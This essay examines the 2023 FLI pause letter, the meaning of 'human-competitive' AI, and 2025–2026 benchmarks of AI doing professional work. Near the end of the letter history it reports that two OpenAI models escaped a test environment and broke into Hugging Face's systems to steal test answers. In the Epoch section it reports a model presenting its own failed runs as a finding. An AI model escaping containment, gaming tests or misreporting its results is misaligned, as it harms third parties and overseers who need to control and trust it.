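# Human-Competitive AI and the Risk That Nonhuman Minds Could Outnumber, Outsmart and Replace People

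## The 2023 open letter and the questions it asked

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of powerful technologies. In it, researchers, executives and others asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and the press began covering it on 29 March. It opens by warning about AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", meaning roughly that they can match or beat people at a task. A few lines later, it asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

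### What FLI proposed, and who signed

FLI proposed a fairly narrow pause. Companies would halt the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify, but systems already on the market could stay there. If the companies did not pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-made content, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to handle the economic and political disruption it expected.

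There was no agreed measure of how "powerful" a model is. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. The institute also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months. As a precedent, it cited recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists halted experiments and then agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

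Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signatories saw the text only when FLI invited them to sign, and FLI acknowledged that some did not agree with all of it. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed. A few early signatures were fake, because the text leaked before its planned release and pranksters added names that FLI had not yet checked. FLI had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its count was 31,810 in August 2026.

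Critics faulted the letter for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought it asked for far too little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, co-author of a paper that the letter cites, objected that it promoted science-fiction scenarios over present harms.

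### Four questions, and four claims inside one of them

The letter centres on four questions that begin "Should we". FLI asked whether to let machines fill information channels with propaganda and falsehood, whether to automate all jobs (including the fulfilling ones), whether to build nonhuman minds that could outnumber, outsmart and replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It wrote that unelected "tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

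These questions are about what people should do, but each presupposes that the outcome it describes is possible. The letter offers little evidence for that. To show that AI systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks, FLI cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study of early experiments with the model by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The institute acknowledged in its FAQs that it might be wrong about how soon much stronger systems would arrive.

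GPT-4 is a language model, a program that developers first train on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Training produces a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file can load it onto many computers at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Two instances of one model have identical training but can work on unrelated jobs, and neither has access to the other's work unless someone connects them.

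An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In a typical design, software gives a language model a goal, and the model produces an action, such as running code or opening a web page. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next action. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times. Most people knew GPT-4 as a chatbot, but the leading models of 2026 also work as agents.

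Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as capable people. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Usage varies a good deal, which affects any claim about when such systems will exist. FLI's FAQs put AGI at the level of "humanity's best at almost any task". Yet in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark spoke as if GPT-4 had already achieved one kind of AGI, the kind that handles language and common knowledge well enough to fool a person. AGI could be dated to 2023 under that definition, but not under the one in the FAQs.

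With these terms in hand, the four verbs in FLI's question come apart into four claims:

- **Outnumber** is a claim about quantity. People multiply by having children, and instances multiply when someone supplies more computing power. But a bare count of instances means little without knowing how much work each one does.
- **Outsmart** is a claim about ability, and in particular about contests. A system might surpass every mathematician at mathematics and still be poor at getting its way against people who are trying to stop it.
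- **Obsolete**, which FLI used as a verb, is a claim about demand. People become obsolete in a role once nobody who needs the work done has a reason to prefer a person.
- **Replace** is a claim about who actually holds the role, whether it is a job, a decision or an office.

AI could outnumber people, outsmart them, make them obsolete or replace them, and none of these outcomes guarantees the others. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s, but professional chess players still have careers. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators without being more intelligent than they were. A company can also replace staff who are not obsolete with a cheaper system that does worse work. Anyone who wants to defend the letter's whole sentence therefore has to explain how one outcome leads to another. They might argue that a very large supply of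 AI instances would push the price of the same work below what a person can live on, or that people who can no longer follow a system's reasoning will stop overruling it.

### Losing work, losing influence, dying out

The word "replace" also leaves open how much people stand to lose. It could mean unemployment, or it could mean disempowerment, the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. The two often go together, because wages are most people's main source of income and the threat to stop working gives them bargaining power. But either can occur without the other. A pensioner with savings and a vote has no job but keeps some influence, while a serf had plenty of work and very little influence.

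Disempowerment ranges from relative, where people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, to absolute, where they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. It could happen if AI systems suddenly seized power or, according to proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument, if AI replaced people step by step without any seizure. Extinction, the death of everyone, would also end human influence, but people could lose their influence and go on living indefinitely.

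The English writer Samuel Butler described almost exactly that outcome in 1863. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he argued that machines were developing as species do, only much faster, and that people were creating their own successors. He expected people to end up standing to machines as horses and dogs stand to people: kept, probably kept well, and no longer in charge. His remedy was to destroy the machines while it was still possible. (George Dyson, who signed the FLI letter, borrowed Butler's title for a book in 1997.)

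Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 lecture. He supposed that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Tegmark cited this passage in his interview with Albergotti and said that nobody had convincingly refuted it. But Tegmark makes too much of the remark. Turing spent only a few sentences on the matter and did not explain why smarter machines would take control, so the passage contains little argument to refute.

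### What followed

The companies did not pause. A year later Aguirre (2024), one of FLI's leaders, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investments in computing infrastructure. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also found no effect on the industry's pace. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate halt and had mainly wanted people to feel safe raising the question. The letter did better by that standard, and Aguirre could list a US executive order on AI, a summit in Britain at which 28 countries signed a declaration on cooperation, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much credit FLI can take for these, because the European Commission had proposed its law in 2021 and ChatGPT's popularity was already drawing politicians' attention.

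The next large campaign by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dropped the six-month limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. FLI's website dates the Statement 22 September 2025, but FLI launched it publicly on 22 October, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The preface lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, and human extinction as separate concerns.

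The ban's scope is less clear than it looks. The preface describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most", and a system could meet the weaker description years before it met the stronger one. The release also reports a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's claim that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence goes further than the poll. He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5% who favoured the unregulated status quo.

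Signature counts for the Statement conflict. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 on launch day. In July 2026, the Statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition, but the Future of Life Institute's main site had shown 134,015 since February. The 71,390 figure is safer to use.

Replacement became the theme in March 2026, when the release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced 33 principles that faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations had worked out in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a "race to replace", in which AI replaces first human creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then people in most jobs and decision-making roles. FLI's 2023 question was about nonhuman minds replacing people,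 whereas the Declaration describes companies replacing people with AI, which leaves power with "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The coalition treats the replacement of humanity itself as a further matter, which it attributes to "an influential fringe". The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI and a requirement that people be able to shut powerful systems down. By 5 December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the Declaration, including the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

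*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from inside the industry, went online on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models reached the open internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). FLI had proposed much more than one company pausing after one accident; it wanted a joint and verifiable halt.

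The staff letter is based on a worry that the 2023 text does not spell out. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of designing their successors. They warn that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They add that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. FLI had made much the same point in its FAQs three years earlier.

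The first version carried 1,171 names, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 1,324 on 2 August, and an opinion article in Deseret News soon afterwards put the total at 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. A rough tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, suggested that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI division DeepMind had signed, though senior people were heavily represented.

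The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. This is a more modest request than the Deseret News writer described, who took the letter as a call to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

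## What "human-competitive" means

The Future of Life Institute used "human-competitive" twice in its letter without defining it. Matching or beating people at a task is only a rough standard, because it doesn't specify which people, which tasks, how often the system has to succeed, or whether its cost matters. The term could include a pocket calculator or exclude GPT-4, depending on how these details are specified.

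"Human-competitive" can mean at least four things: a system's output equals work that experts have accepted from people, the system scores as well as people on a test, it matches people across a wide range of tasks, or a buyer who needs the work done would choose it over a person. FLI's evidence mostly concerned test scores and the range of tasks, but its warning about replacement depends heavily on what buyers would choose.

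### Results that equal accepted human work

The term is older than today's language models. The computer scientist John Koza used it in the title of a 1999 paper, *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms*. Koza worked on genetic programming, in which software generates a population of programs, scores each on how well it solves a problem, and then mutates and recombines the better ones to make the next generation.

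Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted a machine-made result as human-competitive if it met any one of eight criteria. In short form:

1. It matches a past patent, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
2. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal published as new science.
3. It equals or beats an entry in an archive that an international panel of experts maintains.
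4. It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of its mechanical origin.
5. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
6. It equals or beats something that counted as an achievement in its field when it was first discovered.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
8. It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

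Koza knew of 76 qualifying results from genetic programming. One was the rediscovery of an electrical filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917. Another was a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup competition. The standard could evidently be quite low, since an average finish against other software was enough to meet it.

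The criteria became the entry rules for the "Humies", annual prizes for evolutionary computing that began in 2004. The 2018 gold award went to a home monitor for Parkinson's patients that hospitals in Britain and China were already using, according to *Human-Competitive Awards 2018* (Langdon, 2018). *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) found that 29 of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 qualified as publishable science, while only 9 qualified through a competition (a winner could meet several criteria).

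The organisers have since tightened the rules. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* lists four criteria that apply from 2026: a result must be patentable today, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the latest human solution to a hard problem, or win a regulated competition. Equalling an old solution or competing well without winning no longer counts. The Humies also ask for an "arms length" standard, meaning one set by someone other than the author, the author's institution or close associates. Many claims about AI would fail that test, because the company selling the system also chose the standard.

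Koza's criteria apply to a result, though, and not to the system that made it. A program that produces one patentable circuit after ten thousand useless ones passes as easily as a program that never fails. Koza did have a separate measure for this, called computational effort, which *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) describes. If a single run succeeds with probability P, then the chance z of at least one success in R runs is

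z = 1 − (1 − P)^R

Koza set z, the probability of at least one success, at 99% and solved for R, the number of runs required. A method that succeeds in 60% of runs needs 6 runs to reach that probability, and one that succeeds in 20% needs 21. Computational effort is the number of candidate programs the computer must evaluate across all those runs. This measure accounts for unreliability, but only in units of computation, and doesn't compare the result with what a person would have charged.

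### Human-level test scores

FLI drew another kind of evidence from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which described "human-level performance" on professional and academic exams. The best-known result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers in many US states. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, or about the 10th percentile. The Illinois Institute of Technology, where one of the researchers who ran the test was a law professor, announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that an AI program could now perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

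Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The number does match a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than July candidates do. Martínez therefore estimated where the same score would fall among other groups:

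| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among people who passed. The figures for the last two groups are rough estimates because Martínez had no full set of first-timers' scores. He assumed the scores follow a bell curve and worked out its spread from other published data, including New York's pass rate.

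The essays are the half of the bar exam closest to what lawyers do, but GPT-4's essay score is the least reliable part of its result. The graders were lawyers, but they did not report using an official rubric or having trained as bar examiners, and they did not at first grade blind. The multiple-choice score held up better. When Martínez reran that part, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, against 75.7% in the original test. But Martínez found that the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions and worked answers. Among people who passed the exam, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

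So GPT-4 did better than most bar candidates or worse than most lawyers, depending on the comparison group, the section of the exam and the prompt. Martínez argues persuasively that the 90th percentile figure was inflated. But GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270, so it would still have passed unless the essay grades were very wrong. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but the dispute still matters because any "human-level" score involves the same choices.

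A harder problem is how to interpret a machine's exam score. Licensing exams work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can pass the bar can usually also follow up on a client's email and notice when a document is missing. GPT-4's abilities did not go together in the same way. In the scores OpenAI reported, it reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate admissions test, but fell between the 8th and 22nd on Advanced Placement English Literature and below the 5th on Codeforces, a programming contest site. OpenAI wrote in the first lines of its report that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", a qualification FLI left out when it cited the report.

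### Breadth

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute focused on the range of tasks AI could do rather than on scores, describing the AI systems of March 2023 as "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". That is a much lower bar than its standard for AGI, "humanity's best". The title of the Microsoft study it cited in the letter, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, is also a claim about range.

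There is no natural way to count tasks, so it is hard to check whether a system can do "a very wide variety" of them. Researchers have tried to be more exact by separating how many things a system can do from how well it does them. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), grades systems as competent, expert or virtuoso if they reach the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, and it grades narrow and general systems separately. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a virtuoso narrow system, but no general system in the 2024 summary had reached even the competent level.

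*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead measures AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", scoring them from 0% to 100%. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fell short because they lacked many core cognitive abilities. The choice of person matters here as much as it did in the bar exam, because a system could overtake one kind of person years before another. In law, a median skilled adult is a working lawyer, "humanity's best" would be a leading barrister, and a well-educated adult has probably never drafted a contract.

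A system can also do well on many separate tasks and still be unable to do a whole job reliably. Suppose a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it cannot notice and fix them, it will complete the whole job correctly only about 35% of the time. Testing each step separately can therefore make the system seem more capable than it is at the whole job.

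### What a buyer would choose

Employers and customers seldom ask whether a system matches people in general. They want to know what it costs to get an acceptable piece of work. The following figures are invented to illustrate the point. A person charges $75 for a result and always delivers a good one. An AI attempt costs $5, and someone must then spend $15 worth of time checking it. If the attempt fails the check, the buyer tries again. Each attempt therefore costs $20 in all, and if a share p of attempts succeed, the average cost of an accepted result is

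cost per accepted result = $20 ÷ p

At a 60% success rate, a good result costs about $33, less than half the person's price. At 20%, it costs $100, so hiring the person is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the success rate is 20 ÷ 75, or about 27%.

An AI system that fails 40% of the time is worse at this work than the person, yet it is the better purchase. It could cause displacement, meaning that AI takes over a role that people held, even though it doesn't match human performance. A system that does the work flawlessly at $90 a result matches the person but displaces nobody. A cheap, flawless system also displaces nobody if the law requires a licensed person or customers prefer a human.

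Making checks quicker helps more than making the AI cheaper. Even if the $5 attempt were free, the system would have to succeed 20% of the time to break even, because each check would still cost $15. This favours AI in work such as programming, where automated tests can catch many errors at almost no cost, over work where checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it.

Retrying only helps if failures are random. Some tasks may be beyond the system however often it tries, so a buyer might allow one attempt and pass the failures to a person. The average cost is then $20 + $75 × (1 − p), or $50 at a 60% success rate. This is still cheaper than using people alone, and the break-even point is still 27%. But people now do 40% of the tasks, and someone is also paid to do the checking, so the same system at the same success rate displaces far less labour than it would with retries.

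The example also assumes that the checker catches every bad result. If it instead misses one in ten, and each miss costs $1,000 to fix, then at 60% success, 4 attempts in 100 end in a missed error. That adds $40 to the average cost of an attempt and raises the cost of a good result from $33 to $100. People also make mistakes, and a fair comparison would include the cost of those. Still, a modest rate of hidden errors can cancel a very large saving, so a success rate alone is not enough to determine whether a system competes with people.

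### A calculator, a chess engine and an unreliable assistant

A pocket calculator would get full marks on any arithmetic test, but it has no breadth. It might have met Koza's eight criteria if he had not limited them to results from machine intelligence, because an accurate table of logarithms was once a real achievement. For a buyer, it is a far better choice than a person who does arithmetic. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations, and machines ended that occupation without anything most people would call intelligence.

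Chess engines are harder to classify. Their results are far better than people's. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) puts the engine Stockfish 8, at full strength, at about 3,300 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The top human rating in January 2020 was 2,872. If the two ratings were directly comparable, the engine would score about 92% of the available points in a match against that player, but the comparison is loose because engines and people mostly play in separate pools. Stockfish is also free, so a player who wants to know the best move has no reason to pay a grandmaster for it.

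But people also want other things from chess players. Spectators pay to watch a human contest, and someone looking for a practice partner may want an opponent who makes the kinds of mistakes people make. Simply weakening an engine does not produce such an opponent. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of Stockfish limited in how many moves ahead they could look, and measured how often each chose the move a human player had made. The version that looked 15 moves ahead matched people most often, and the version that looked one move ahead matched them more often than the one that looked five ahead. The weaker versions did not play more like weak players. An engine can therefore be superhuman at chess but still be a poor substitute for people in some of the roles chess players fill.

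GPT-4 was roughly this kind of fluent but unreliable assistant. OpenAI warned that it made up facts and made reasoning errors. Such a system does well on breadth and often on exams, and it will sometimes produce a result that meets Koza's criteria. There is no single answer to whether it is human-competitive, because whether anyone should use it in place of a person depends on the job. If the job is to list possible product names, checking takes seconds and a bad suggestion does no harm. If the job is to write a legal brief, someone must look up every case it cites, and missing one invented case can seriously harm the client.

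### The objection that the phrase describes imagined minds

Some of the sharpest criticism of the phrase came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", the cited 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) accused FLI of steering attention to "imagined 'powerful digital minds' with 'human-competitive intelligence'".

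Gebru and colleagues object partly to the priorities. They list harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data to build products, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that FLI was "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given". Gebru and colleagues also object to the language. Describing software as a mind, they argue, leads people to believe a sentient being is behind the text and to trust it uncritically. It also attributes agency to the software, when companies decide what to build and deploy and should answer for the results.

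They are right about the wording. Exam results are evidence about outputs, but "human-competitive intelligence" describes a property of the machine. FLI then wrote of "nonhuman minds" as though the exams had also shown that machines have minds. None of the four readings requires a machine to have a mind, and the letter would have been clearer without the word "minds".

AI could still replace people without having a mind, however. Calculators had no minds, yet human computers lost their occupation to them. If a firm can get acceptable translations from software at a fifth of the price, the translator is in the same position whether or not the software understands French. FLI replied similarly in its FAQs that AI systems were growing more powerful "regardless how we name it". AI can also outsmart people in a narrow contest without having a mind, as Stockfish does in chess.

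On the economic reading, the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. A system displaces someone when an employer or an official decides to use it, which raises the question Gebru and colleagues wanted at the centre, that of who is responsible. Large-scale displacement could also worsen the concentration of power in a few companies, their third complaint. They disagreed with FLI mainly about whether much more capable systems were a realistic prospect that deserved attention in 2023, and no definition of "human-competitive" can settle that.

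## How well AI systems now do people's work

The tests researchers use in 2026 resemble paid work much more closely than the bar exam did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long each task takes people. Other groups test AI on real freelance projects or their own staff's routine work. The best AI agents do well when the instructions are clear and software can check the answer, but they do noticeably worse when someone has to judge quality.

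### How long a task AI can complete

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

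p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, p is one half.

The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months averages one doubling every 4.2 months, so the recent pace is somewhat faster, although the change of tasks makes this comparison rough.

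An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the agent itself may not work that long. Few employers would accept a failure rate of one half. If b is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, 90% on tasks of 3 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

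The horizon itself is also uncertain. METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 in January, but only 31 of those tasks take people 8 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that METR often guessed how long people would need for the longest tasks instead of timing them.

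The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

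A steady doubling time doesn't mean that AI is improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark horizons give little information about ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. Naam's figures imply that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

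Naam estimated those models' horizons from Epoch AI's index of general capability rather than using measurements by METR. He also discusses the objection that staff may bring AI some problems that nobody could solve. Accounting for both points could narrow the gap, but a factor of 33 is so large that the messiness of real work probably explains a good part of it.

### Freelance projects, code and professional tasks

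Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid work AI agents can do from start to finish. It consists of 240 self-contained freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The automation rate is the share of projects in which evaluators judge that the agent's work meets the standard a client would expect of a professional.

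The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best rate had reached 15.8% by July 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of that gain may have come from the supporting software, which the testers upgraded at the same time. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model on a high-effort setting, while the three other models with a result scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

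Even the best agent fails on most of the projects, but a client could still save money by having it try each project once and paying a person to do the ones it gets wrong. The average project is worth about $583, so at a 2.5% success rate this saves money only if an attempt and the check on it together cost less than about $15. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit is about $241, the price of ten hours of professional time at the projects' average rate. The saving would be smaller if the agent succeeded mainly on the cheaper projects.

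Automated tests make code easy to check, but good code has to do more than pass them. METR found that software maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would reject many AI-written changes that pass the tests, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, therefore built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented it in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version, in which an agent receives a copy of an open-source project and one reported problem and works on a fix without help. Graders then run tests the agent has not seen and apply a rubric that maintainers wrote. The rubric covers whether the fix works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's conventions.

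Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026 on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark Cognition had released in October. It was the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Cognition deliberately picks hard problems, so maintainers would probably accept a larger share of the model's routine changes.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI systems on work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared an AI system's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

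These figures are far higher than the Remote Labor Index results from the same months, but the two tests set different standards. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, and the AI only has to do as well as one expert did. A document can be judged better than the expert's and still contain an error that would make a client refuse to pay for it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. Early in 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI tools three tasks from his work, and the tools failed all three. Epoch AI reported that Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive web page for an economic model, but that factual errors and missing parts made it unusable. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at that task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

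Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the output against the rubric they would use for an employee, on which 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

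A manager could easily miss some of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included too much information. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple chart.

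Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met mostly the easier items on the rubric. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Someone at Epoch would have had to reject or revise every output.

Epoch tried again in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

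Epoch's choice of tasks makes AI look a little worse than it is, though. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always look unable to do the job based on the tasks that remain.

### Being right once and being right every time

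An average score doesn't show whether an AI system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Suppose two systems each process 95% of a firm's invoices correctly. The first always fails on handwritten invoices, which make up the remaining 5%, while the second makes mistakes at random. If each system processes every invoice five times, the first gets 95% of them right all five times, but the second only about 77%.

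The second system is much harder for the firm to use, because staff cannot tell where its next mistake will be and have to check everything. With the first, they can give the handwritten invoices to a person and trust the system with the rest.

### Work that the tests leave out

Nearly all of these tests take place on a computer. Anthropic lists one robotics benchmark, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and the next best model 39.4%, but it is a simulation. The scores above are weak evidence of how soon a machine could do physical work, such as a nurse handling a patient or an electrician repairing old wiring.

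The tests also end when the agent hands in its work, whereas many jobs consist largely of looking after something for months. ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, is somewhat closer to such jobs, as agents must handle changing duties and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If the days' outcomes were independent, an agent with a 69.6% success rate would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time.

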